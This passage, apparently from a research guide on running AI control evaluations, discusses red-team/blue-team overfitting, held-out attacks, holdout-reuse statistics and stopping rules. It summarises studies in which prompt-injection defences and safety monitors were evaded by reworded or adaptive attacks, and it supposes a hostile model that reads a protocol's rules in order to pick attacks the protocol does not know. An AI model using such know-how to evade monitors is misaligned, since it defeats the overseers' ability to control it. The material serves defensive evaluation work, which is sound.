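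They also gave an attacker the text of the four rules and five tries to rewrite each of 113 blocked attacks. The attacker got 38 past the rules, about a third. This probably understates the problem, because each rewritten attack had to keep its original target, and in 50 cases the target itself triggered a rule. A real attacker could often choose a different target. The attacker got 60% of the other 63 attacks past the rules.

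One more update caught all 38, while false alarms rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. Liang and colleagues see this as evidence that the system adapts quickly, but the attacker got no turn against the updated rules.

### Defences that reacted to the wrong things

A protocol that relies on surface features may lose usefulness as well as safety. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested small open models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection. They used 97 ordinary agent tasks and 350 difficult prompts, of which 289 were attacks and 61 were harmless technical texts with words like "bypass" and "override".

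| Model | Attacks detected | Harmless texts refused | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 82.7% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3 8B with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 8B with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.8% | 0% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B with StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% | 1.0% |

The original Llama model detected most of the attacks, so their difficulty alone can't explain why the trained versions missed them. The size of the drop in detection is less informative, because Li and Zhao built the set around particular failures, including attacks that an original model refuses and a trained one obeys. A random sample of attacks might show a much smaller drop.

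Trigger words don't explain all of the lost usefulness. StruQ and SecAlign models failed at the first step in 47% to 77% of tasks, before reading any outside text. StruQ models mostly produced commands that the software couldn't read, which suggests that the training had damaged their ability to use tools.

Training on attacks doesn't always do this much harm. A third defence, Meta SecAlign, completed 85.6% of tasks and almost never refused harmless texts. But it detected fewer attacks than its original model (68.0% versus 79.6%).

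### A defence that worked on new families

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on attacks absent from training. Its defence strengthens or weakens the output of some of a language model's attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other, without changing the model's weights. The researchers trained it on 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones from three types of attack, then tested it on 2,115 new prompts from those three types and six others. On average, the five defended models rejected 96.58% of attacks.

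Without the defence, the models rejected on average about 72% of attacks from the three types used in training and 71% from the other six, so the two groups were about equally strong. With the defence, the models rejected about 95% and 97%, so there was no overfitting by the definition used here.

Five of the six new attack types use an automated search similar to that of one type in training, so they may not be very new. To address this, Obidov and colleagues trained another version only on undisguised harmful requests, and it still rejected 96.44% of attacks. The defended models still answered about 98% of ordinary harmless requests.

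The defence rejected 85.23% of attacks that were adapted to it. These attacks were of two types, and the version trained on plain requests had rejected about 95% of ordinary attacks of those types. This drop isn't evidence of overfitting, because adaptive attacks are stronger. The same reasoning applies to some of the much larger drops that Nasr and colleagues found when they adapted their attacks to published defences.

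The results probably differ from CAITLYN's partly because the models already refused most harmful requests, so the defence could strengthen a general ability. CAITLYN's program had to write rules from a few examples of attacks that everything else had missed. The variety of attacks in training may also matter, since the CoDeL defender did better on a separate test when its attacker kept changing.

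Two detectors also did well on unfamiliar attacks. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) built new attacks from parts that were absent from training, and its detector caught 88.0% of them with 4.7% false alarms. The detector was almost perfect in an easier version of that test, but the paper warns that such a score can't rule out a shortcut, because all the attacks might share some accidental feature that the harmless examples lack.

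None of these systems is a control protocol, and together they don't suggest a typical amount of overfitting that an organiser could subtract from a score, so each protocol needs its own test.

### Warning signs

The easiest sign to check for is a large drop in the share of attacks stopped when the attacks are reworded. Someone who hasn't read the protocol rewrites each known attack once, keeping its goal, and the organiser confirms that the new versions work about as well as the old ones against the reference protocol. If the protocol under test stops 95% of the originals but only 60% of the rewrites, it depends heavily on wording. Liang and colleagues gave the rewriter the rules and several tries, which is a useful but different test because it also makes the attacks stronger.

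The organiser should also check the protocol for safeguards that look for a detail of a specific attack, such as an exact phrase, file name or message length. The blue team should be able to explain the general weakness each one addresses. The organiser can then switch these safeguards off one at a time and rerun the archived attacks. If only the attack that prompted the safeguard gets through, the safeguard is probably too narrow.

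Another sign is that the protocol improves against old attacks but not new ones. Suppose that over four rounds it stops 60%, 75%, 88% and 96% of known attacks, but 60%, 62%, 59% and 61% of fresh ones. With 100 fresh attacks per round, the standard error is about 5 points, so the fresh scores show no clear change. The protocol could still be improving if the red team is improving at the same rate. Running the newest attacks against both the old and new protocols would help settle this, though attacks tuned to the new protocol may do worse against the old one.

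False alarms can reveal overfitting without any new attacks. The organiser can add words or file types that are common in the archive to honest tasks, then compare the alarm rate with the rate after matched neutral changes, as Li and colleagues did. For example, a monitor that stops an engineer's ordinary request to "override the timeout" is probably reacting to the word "override".

### When stopping known attacks is still worthwhile

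A blue team might reply that known attacks are the ones a hostile model is most likely to try. Red teams tend to find the easiest attacks first, and a model might well do the same. CAITLYN's four rules halved the overall attack success rate even though they did nothing against most of the remaining families.

How much a protocol that mainly stops known attacks helps depends on whether the model can tell which attacks are known. Suppose a protocol stops 95% of known attacks and 40% of others, and 70% of the attacks a model might think of are known. A model that chooses at random will fail about 79% of the time. A model that has read the rules, or published accounts of earlier tests, can avoid the known attacks and will fail only 40% of the time.

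The reply is strongest if the developer would shut the model down after catching it once, because a model that can't tell which attacks the blue team knows would then take a large risk with every attempt. Otherwise, the model can keep trying attacks until it reaches one the blue team has never seen.

Some repairs also remove the underlying weakness. If the blue team takes away an agent's access to a database it never needed, every attack that relies on that access fails, including those nobody has thought of. Such a repair will raise the score on new attacks that use the same access, so the organiser can check whether it worked.

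A protocol that fails to stop known attacks isn't ready for use. But the organiser should report scores on known and new attacks separately, and a developer deciding how far to trust a model should rely on the score for new attacks.

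## Keeping some red-team strategies held out

The archive holds only known attacks. To get a score on new attacks, the organiser has to set something aside before the rounds begin, and what the score means depends on what was set aside.

### What to hold out

| What the organiser keeps back | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Single attempts, picked at random | The protocol stops further attempts of kinds the blue team has already met |
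| Whole families of attack | The protocol also stops some kinds that the blue team didn't prepare for |
| Tasks | The safeguards still work when the agent does a different job |
| An independent red team | A team with this skill, access and budget couldn't beat this version |

Holding out single attempts is easiest, but it tests the blue team least. Suppose a red team writes 200 attacks, 20 versions of each of ten ideas, and the organiser keeps a random 50 secret. The blue team will almost certainly see all ten ideas among the other 150. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested attack detectors on 4,047 recorded sessions of AI agents. They treat the score from a random split as a ceiling, because every kind of attack appears in both the training and the test data. They consider the score on an attack family missing from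 training more relevant to deployment. When they held out a family, they also held out honest sessions from the same hosts, which makes it harder for a detector to score well just by recognising a host.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested software that screens web requests and sends suspicious ones to a slower examiner. They held each of seven attack families in turn out of the data used for training and for setting thresholds. When they trained one detector ten times without one of the families, it sent on between 50% and 81% of that family's attacks, depending on the training run. It sent on nearly all of them when the family was in its training data. Since results varied this much between runs, an organiser shouldn't apply one trained monitor's score to a copy that the blue team retrains later.

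A monitor can have been trained on an attack family that is new to the blue team. Two commercial models in the same study sent on at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, but their makers haven't disclosed the training data, which may contain these public attacks. Kisielewicz and colleagues therefore also tried attacks published after each model's release. One model sent on all 9 and the other sent on 4 of 5. These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small. Many control monitors are also language models, so the organiser should prefer unpublished attacks for the held-out set.

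The organiser should group attacks into families by the weakness they exploit. Attacks with different names may depend on the same weakness, in which case holding out only one of them tests little. The blue team should not take part in the grouping, since it would learn which attacks are being held out.

Familiar tasks can also inflate a monitor's score. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on records of AI agents using tools in 80 tasks. One detector saw only details such as tool names and the length of responses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. Zavrak attributes the drop to the detector learning which tools belong to which task instead of learning to spot attacks. A detector that read the content of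 the tool calls dropped less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

In *Async Control*, Cooper Stickland, Michelfeit and colleagues held out one software environment in a control exercise at UK AISI, and their final set of monitors missed 6% of attacks there. Organisers who do this should let the red team practise in the held-out environment after the freeze, because otherwise the unfamiliar setting handicaps both teams.

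Holding out an entire red team supports the strongest claim. Its members should have had no contact with the blue team and share no tools or ideas with the regular red team. An outsider like the METR staff member who red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring could fill this role. A weak team would make the claim unreliable, so the organiser should first test the team's skill on protocols with planted weaknesses.

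### Attacks written before the freeze

Writing attacks early and sealing them keeps them secret, but it conflicts with the order of moves because their author has then moved first, even if the organiser runs the attacks last. The average score against sealed attacks measures how well the protocol generalises to attacks the blue team hasn't seen, but the worst case may be far lower. Suppose an organiser seals 40 attacks in March and the blue team freezes its protocol in June. The protocol stops 38 of the 40, or 95%. The attacks' author then reads the protocol, spends a week reworking ten of them, and gets seven past it. The 95% figure is correct for the sealed attacks, but it doesn't account for an opponent who knows the safeguards.

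Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that a former OpenAI monitor missed at most 0.5% of attacks from existing methods but up to 23.0% of newly optimised attacks. They had tuned the new attacks only against substitute monitors.

The web-screening study has a similar result for held-out families. One commercial model had sent on at least 97.6% of every family, but an automated search that could see its scores and adapt got 43% of held-out attacks past it within 300 queries. Some of this was luck, because the model's answers vary. When Kisielewicz and colleagues resubmitted the successful attacks, the model sent them on in 60% of its answers. The other commercial model gives the same answer every time, so the 26% of attacks that got past it within 150 queries would do so again.

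A third comparison exaggerates the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates on fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. But the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so part of the difference comes from how the cases were chosen.

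The remedy is to hold out attackers instead of finished attacks. These can be people or programs that generate attacks, as long as the blue team hasn't practised against them. The attackers start after the freeze, read whatever the rules allow and adapt their attacks to the protocol. The organiser fixes their budget and the version of any program beforehand, so nobody can change either after seeing early results.

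Sealed attacks are still worth keeping. *AutoDojo* (2026), the paper behind one of the adaptive test suites used on CoDeL, reports that its attack program sometimes did worse than a simple fixed attack, mostly against weak defences but occasionally against strong ones when the search had a limited budget. A real attacker could try both and use whichever worked better on each target, so the held-out team should receive the sealed attacks when it starts. The organiser should then report one score for the sealed attacks as written and another for the best attacks the team has after adapting. To prove when someone wrote a sealed attack, the organiser can publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, without revealing the contents.

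### How a held-out set wears out

A sealed set gives a fair measure of generalisation the first time the organiser uses it. If the blue team learns the score, adjusts its protocol and asks for another score, the new protocol depends partly on the set. After enough repetitions, the set measures generalisation no better than the archive does, even if the blue team has never read the sealed attacks.

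Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training samples and 10,000 held-out samples, each with 10,000 variables and a label of +1 or −1. The labels were coin flips unrelated to the variables, so no method could predict them with a true accuracy above 50%.

A simulated analyst then selected variables as a careful person might, by measuring each one's correlation with the label in the training data and checking it against the held-out set. It kept only variables whose correlations had the same sign in both sets and a size of at least 1/√10,000, or 0.01, in each. From these it took the 500 with the largest training correlations and combined them in a majority vote to predict the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training data and the held-out set,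 but did no better than guessing on fresh data.

Many small errors add up. A variable with a chance correlation of 0.01 is nearly useless alone, but 500 of them shift the combined vote towards the right label by about 0.01 × √500 = 0.22 standard deviations. This gives an apparent accuracy of about 59%, and most of the selected variables had chance correlations above the minimum.

A blue team can make the same mistake. Suppose it has several hundred small settings that make no real difference to safety, and it checks the held-out score after changing each one. If it keeps every change that happened to raise the score, the final protocol will look much better on the held-out set than it is. Picking the best of twenty finished protocols uses the set only once, but here the blue team uses each score to build the next protocol.

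### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues offer two ways to make a held-out set last longer. Both put a program between the analyst and the set to limit what the analyst learns from it. In a control evaluation, the first method, Thresholdout, would compare a protocol's score on known attacks with its score on held-out ones.

1. The organiser chooses a tolerance, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget B. The program adds a small random amount to the tolerance.
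2. The blue team submits a protocol, and the program measures the share of known attacks and the share of held-out attacks that it stops.
3. The program checks whether the two shares differ by more than the tolerance, adding fresh noise to the comparison.
4. If they don't, it returns the score on known attacks. The blue team could have worked this out alone, so it learns only that the held-out score is close.
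5. If they do, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the tolerance.
6. Once the budget reaches zero, it answers no more questions.

The blue team can ask a great many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out set. In another version, 20 of the variables carried real information about the label, and the analyst could still build a good classifier from them.

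The proven guarantee needs far more data than any red team could produce. With ten questions, a budget of two, answers within 10 points of the truth and 95% confidence, the formula requires about two million held-out attacks. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these settings for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings and 10,000 samples, but that is still a lot of attacks. The budget would also run out quickly if the held-out attacks were harder than the known ones, because the two scores would then differ every time, whether or not the protocol overfitted.

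### SparseValidate

The second method, SparseValidate, returns a single bit each time and suits control evaluations better.

1. The organiser sets a maximum number of questions and a maximum number of alarms.
2. The blue team submits a protocol with a yes-or-no question, such as whether it stops fewer than 90% of the held-out attacks. A yes is an alarm.
3. The program answers yes or no and reveals nothing else.
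4. When either maximum is reached, the set closes.

The proof works by counting the possible histories of answers the blue team could have seen. Suppose that, for any protocol chosen without knowledge of the held-out set, there is a 0.1% chance that the set gives a misleading answer. The blue team's tenth protocol can depend on the set only through the earlier answers. Each possible history of those answers leads to one tenth protocol, which has its own 0.1% chance of a misleading answer. The risk of a misleading tenth answer is therefore at most 0.1% times the number of histories.

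With at most two alarms, Dwork and colleagues' formula counts the ways to place zero, one or two alarms in ten positions:

1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

The chance that the tenth answer is misleading grows from 0.1% to at most 5.6%. This figure is cautious. Only nine answers come before the tenth question, and a second alarm among them would already have closed the set, so there are only 10 possible histories and the risk is at most 1%. Adding up the possible histories for all ten questions (1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55) gives a risk of at most 5.5% that any of the ten answers is misleading.

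#### How many attacks this takes

The same counting shows how many held-out attacks an organiser needs. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, use a standard formula for the size of a test set,

n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and N is the number of results that must all be accurate. If the blue team reacts to each answer, N has to include every protocol it might have submitted after every possible history. The table applies the formula to ten tests, with an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence.

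| What the blue team learns after each test | N | Held-out attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all ten tests are over | 10 | 300 |
| Pass or fail, and the set closes at the second failure | 55 | 385 |
| Pass or fail, with no limit on failures | 1,023 | 531 |
| The exact score | More than 10³² | About 3,900 |
| The exact score, with a new set for each test | 10 | 3,000 in total |

Reporting only pass or fail instead of exact scores reduces the number of attacks needed by thousands. Limiting the number of failures saves only a few more attacks over ten tests, but far more in a longer series. For a hundred tests, the formula gives 611 attacks with the limit and about 3,650 without it.

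### A rule for the organiser

The organiser should return only pass or fail, count the failures, and retire the held-out set when the count reaches a limit written down in advance. In the example above, the measured share of attacks stopped can be off by 10 points, so an organiser who wants a protocol to stop at least 80% of such attacks should set the pass mark at 90%.

Counting failures works well if the blue team usually passes. A team whose first protocols are poor would reach a limit of two failures almost immediately. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, count passes instead. If a bad protocol has a chance p of passing by luck, and the held-out set closes after k passes or s tests, then the chance that at least one bad protocol passes is at most sᵏ × p. With ten tests, a 0.1% chance of a lucky pass and closure at the first pass, the bound is 1%. If the organiser allows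 a second pass, it rises to 10%. The organiser should decide before the first test whether to count passes or failures, and should choose whichever they expect to be rarer.

If the organiser tells the blue team that its protocol "only just" failed, or which family caused the failure, the answer reveals more than the one bit the rule allows, and the calculation no longer holds. The system built by Hubis and colleagues prevents some of this by encrypting the test set and giving access only to the people who label the data, never to the developers. It still relies on the two groups not talking to each other. A green team would be a natural choice to keep the held-out attacks. UK AISI's control exercise had one, according to Cooper Stickland in *AI Control Needs Redteaming*.

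A team that has used a set too often can fix this by switching to a new one. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), a study of how numbers leak through related prompts, tested some of its attackers on the same data several times during development. It then confirmed its main results on newly generated data, with the attacker unchanged. A blue team in the same position should freeze its protocol before the organiser draws the new set.

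### An opponent is not a random sample

These guarantees assume that the held-out attacks are chosen at random. Thresholdout's guarantee assumes that each attack is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. SparseValidate's guarantee requires only that the set is drawn at random and that the chance of a misleading answer is known for any single protocol, but the attack counts in the table also assume independent draws.

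A red team's attacks rarely meet these conditions. If it writes 400 attacks by varying eight ideas, they may provide little more information than eight independent attacks. The organiser can ask the red team for a large pool of attacks and draw the held-out set from it at random. The guarantee then covers the protocol's average score on that pool.

A pass on a sealed set doesn't show that a protocol would hold against a hostile model, which would choose its attack to suit the protocol instead of drawing one from the pool. Griffin and colleagues point out that attacks produced for a test only stand in for whatever a deployed model might do, and that anyone who relies on the results has to argue why they are informative. A pass is therefore a good reason to go on to a held-out red team, but it can't replace one.

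Held-out teams also become less useful with each use, although no formula describes how fast. Once the blue team has read a held-out team's logs, it knows some of that team's habits and favourite tools. Even if the blue team learns only that its defence failed, it knows that this team found a way through. The organiser should use each held-out team for one final score and then treat its methods as known.

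### Releasing the attacks after the score

Withholding attacks from the blue team can leave its protocol weaker than it could be, so an organiser needs a good reason to hide a serious weakness from the people able to fix it. In UK AISI's *Stress-testing asynchronous monitoring of AI coding agents*, the first monitor missed up to 67% of attacks. The best monitor of the third round, built after its designers had studied logs from earlier rounds, missed at most 6%.

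The answer is to delay the release instead of withholding the attacks for good.

1. During development, the blue team receives the log of every successful attack by the regular red team.
2. The organiser uses the sealed attacks for pass-or-fail tests. When the set retires, its attacks join the archive and the blue team may study them.
3. After the final freeze, the held-out team reads the protocol, adapts and attacks. The organiser records the score.
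4. The blue team then receives everything the held-out team produced, including failed attempts, notes and programs.
5. The blue team repairs the protocol.
6. The organiser recruits a new held-out team to attack the repaired version.

UK AISI already passes its findings on in a similar way. *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes UK AISI's tests of successive versions of a monitor at Anthropic. UK AISI found weaknesses in every version, and its best attacks later informed Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Because UK AISI tested successive versions, it was a held-out team only for the first, by the definition used here.

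The schedule takes time and skilled people. An organiser with six red-teamers might put four on the regular team and hold back two, which gives the blue team less practice and still leaves a fairly small team for the final test. Former members of the regular team can't join the held-out team, because the blue team already knows how they work. Hiring from outside, or giving new people an attack program that the blue team has never faced, is more expensive but keeps the final test fair.

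If a held-out attack also works against a system already in use, the organiser should tell the blue team the same day, even if disclosure was scheduled for later. The organiser should then mark the attack as known and replace it before the final test.

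## Deciding when to stop

A red team could always search for another week, so the organiser has to decide when to end the exercise. The stopping rule limits what anyone can claim about the result.

| The organiser stops when | Claim this supports | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A set number of rounds is over | The protocol got this score after this many rounds | The next round might have broken it |
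| The red team has spent its budget | A red team with this skill, access and budget did no better | A stronger team might |
| A set number of attacks in a row have failed | Attacks like these succeed less often than some limit | Anyone who waits long enough will see such a run |
| The equilibrium gap is small | Neither team's search found a much better strategy | Both searches may have missed one |
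| Few kinds of successful attack seem to remain undiscovered | The same search would rarely find a new kind soon | The search may have stopped exploring |

Fixed rounds and fixed budgets are hard to manipulate, because nobody can shorten or extend them after seeing the scores. However, either can run out while the red team is still finding new attacks every day. The other rules are meant to measure whether the search is nearly finished, but they depend on statistical assumptions that often don't hold in red-teaming.

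### Stopping when the blue team is ahead

The worst rule is to keep playing until the blue team passes. Suppose a protocol stops 80% of attacks, and the organiser requires it to stop 84 out of 100. It will pass by luck about 20% of the time. If the blue team's repairs make no real difference and the organiser stops at the first pass, the chance that the protocol passes within ten rounds is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

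The recorded score will also be too high. In the round it passes, this protocol will have stopped about 86 attacks on average, nearly six more than expected from its true success rate.

According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s. In 1954 Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". The practice remains common, and in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. People can do this without being dishonest. The lead researcher on a well-known study of "power posing" recalled that checking along the way had seemed like a way to save money, and an organiser with a tired red team might reason the same way.

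A confirming round removes most of the problem. After the first pass, the blue team changes nothing, the red team runs new attacks, and only the new result counts. A poor protocol now has to pass twice by luck, which happens 0.89 × 0.2, or about 18%, of the time if a failed confirmation ends the exercise. If the blue team can instead return to ordinary rounds after a failed confirmation, and still gets ten of them in all, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.2)¹⁰, or about 34%.

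The confirming round has a 20% chance of a lucky pass, however many rounds came before. The organiser can therefore use almost any rule to end development, as long as a fresh test follows and nobody counts the earlier scores. Making that test harder to pass by luck helps more than refining the rule. With 400 attacks instead of 100 and the same 84% pass mark, the protocol in this example would pass less than 3% of the time.

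### Counting failed attacks

If attacks succeed with probability p and each trial is independent, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this drops below 5% at n = 299, so an organiser who runs 299 attacks and sees them all fail can rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more takes 2,995 attacks. As a rough guide, if n attacks all fail, the organiser can rule out any rate above 3/n at the same confidence.

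The organiser has to choose n beforehand and count from a fixed starting point. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time, and the organiser stops as soon as 20 in a row have failed. The chance that any particular 20 attempts all fail is only 12%, but a run of 20 failures will occur eventually, after about 72 attempts on average. By then the red team will have succeeded about seven times. If the organiser reports only the last 20 attempts, the protocol will look far better than it is.

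Independence is the harder condition to meet. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial, because the attempts are parts of a single campaign. Kaur thinks counting them separately is the most likely way for evaluators to misuse these formulas in their own favour.

An organiser can get many independent trials of one finished attack by running it in fresh scenarios, but the result applies only to that attack. Testing whether red teams can find a working attack at all requires each trial to be a whole campaign by new people with no shared notes. Few organisers could run 299 such campaigns. If three independent campaigns all fail, the same formula rules out only success rates above 63%.

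When many attacks are variations on one idea, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics and divides the number of attacks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the size of each group of similar attacks, and ρ is the correlation within a group. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 299 attacks count as roughly 157 independent ones.

### How much a clean record should change anyone's mind

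A limit on the success rate doesn't tell the organiser how likely it is that the protocol is safe. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Let q₁ be the chance that a trial succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is safe. When n independent trials all fail, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of

Λ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

A factor of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a factor near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur calculates the factor, Λ, for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If an unsafe model would fail on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, seeing no harmful answers gives Λ = 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 44%. A single harmful answer among the 520 would have been stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe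 by 1.54.

The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀. One failure by the earlier red team, which breaks 90% of weak protocols and 10% of strong ones, provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the AdvBench calculation. If the team breaks 85% of strong protocols instead, it has to fail in six separate campaigns to provide the same evidence. If an attack method works equally often on safe and unsafe systems, its failure provides no evidence, even if it usually succeeds.

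A high attack success rate is therefore a poor reason to choose an attack method for a test. The organiser also needs to know how well the method works against sound protocols. The organiser can estimate q₁ by planting weaknesses, but q₀ is harder to estimate because no protocol is known to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q₀, which is cautious because it makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

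Developers can also use the formula to decide how long a test should be. Kaur requires Λ to be at most 1/(L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds before testing that the system is unsafe. If L is 100 and the odds are even, Λ has to fall to 0.01. Reaching that level takes 915 clean trials when the test has to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.5%, but 92,097 when it has to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. For the rarest harms, Kaur advises developers to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger tests.

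### A test that stays valid whenever it stops

A plan for exactly 299 trials is awkward if the money runs out at 250 or one attack succeeds at trial 280. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) provided the basis for a more flexible method, the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a running score after every trial. Testing stops when the score reaches a limit.

Suppose an organiser expects attacks to succeed about 1% of the time and wants to reject the claim that they succeed at least 10% of the time. The score starts at 1.

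- After each failed attack, the organiser multiplies the score by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.
- After each successful attack, the organiser multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1.
- If the score reaches 20, the organiser stops and rejects the claim.

Thirty-two failed attacks in a row are enough, since 1.1³² is about 21. If one attack succeeds, the organiser needs 56 failures instead. A fixed-length test would need 29 failures and no successes, so being able to stop at any time requires three extra trials when every attack fails.

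To see why the score can be checked after every attack, think of it as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim. If attacks succeed exactly 10% of the time, each bet multiplies her money on average by

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

She has no advantage, and at higher success rates she loses on average. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, she could plan to stop there and would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a game that gives her no advantage. So the chance of wrongly rejecting the claim is at most 5%, no matter how often the organiser looks. This follows from Ville's inequality. Ramdas and colleagues call such methods "anytime-valid" and stress that the decision to stop can be made for any reason, including an unplanned one.

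The limit of 20 can be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an organiser who commits to a maximum number of trials can use a lower limit, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past that maximum. With a maximum of 29 trials, for example, the limit can drop to 15.8, a score that can be reached only if all 29 trials are failures.

Wald's test also has a lower limit of 1/20. If the score falls that far, the organiser can reject the claim that the success rate is 1% or less. Two successes in the first 18 attempts are enough. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for choosing between two exact success rates, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average.

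The score is harder to interpret when the true success rate is between the two. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, for example, the score tends to fall, even though 5% is below 10%. The organiser should therefore set a maximum number of trials and report the result as inconclusive if the score reaches neither limit by then.

#### Why a protocol can fail early but not pass early

The 5% guarantee still holds if the red team changes its attack after every attempt, but a score of 20 then rejects only the claim that every attempt had at least a 10% chance of success. The red team may have started badly and still be learning.

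Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, prove a limit on how early an audit can pass a system. In their setting, an auditor has a budget of m observations to search for a group of inputs on which an AI system performs below a set standard. To pass the system, the auditor has to reject the claim that this search will find such a group within the budget. Before the budget runs out, an anytime-valid test can reject this claim when it is false no more often than the test is allowed to reject it when it is true, because an auditor who has found nothing in 50 attempts might have learned just enough to succeed on the next one.

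An organiser can fail a protocol early, because a weakness already found doesn't go away when the auditor continues. But the organiser should let the red team use its whole search budget before starting any count that could pass the protocol.

Zhou and colleagues also ran simulated audits of a system with a hidden weak spot. An auditor who knew where to look could expose it with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often missed it and passed the system. Those passes were correct about the particular audit, but the researchers warn that readers could mistake them for evidence that the system is robust. They prove that a pass supports this broader conclusion only if the auditor is strong enough to find a failure whenever one exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

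### Estimating what remains undiscovered

Software testers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs, because a fuzzer can run forever. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, describes one simple policy, which is to stop when discoveries become rare, for instance when the fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of the code in 15 minutes.

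Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a more precise method during their wartime codebreaking. They wanted to know how likely it was that the next German naval message would use a key they had never seen. They estimated this by dividing the number of keys seen exactly once by the number of messages decoded, which is now called the Good–Turing estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the estimate in a simulation. In the first 2,000 messages, 802 keys appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

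In a control evaluation, the organiser can count kinds of successful attack, where attacks belong to the same kind if they exploit the same weakness. Suppose the red team has succeeded 40 times against a frozen protocol, and six kinds appear only once. The estimate is

6 / 40 = 15%.

If six of 40 successful attacks are each the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is 6/40, or 15%. This is because a success picked at random from the 40 would have been new, had it come last, only if it was one of those six. If the 40 successes took 400 attempts, the chance that the next attempt will both succeed and reveal a new kind is about 6/400, or 1.5%.

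The estimate depends on how the organiser sorts the attacks into kinds. If every different wording counts as a new kind, the estimate will be close to 100%, and if all thefts of data count as one kind, it may be close to zero. The organiser should write the sorting rule before seeing the attacks.

The estimate can be too high when one attack reveals several weaknesses. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that this was common in fuzzing, where one run can reach hundreds of new pieces of code. Testers who waited for the ordinary estimate to fall below a threshold wasted about seven times as much time as those who used an improved version, which counts the runs that contain at least one thing seen only once instead of the things themselves. If four of the six weaknesses in the example came from one attack and the other two came from separate attacks, the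 estimate falls to 3/40, or 7.5%.

#### The bias from adaptive search

The more dangerous error makes the estimate too low. The Good–Turing method assumes that each observation is a random draw from the same source, but a red team learns as it goes. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies fuzzers that use feedback from earlier inputs to choose new ones. The chance of finding a particular bug rises as such a search runs, so estimates designed for random testing "systematically and substantially" understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusts them might stop a search that needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

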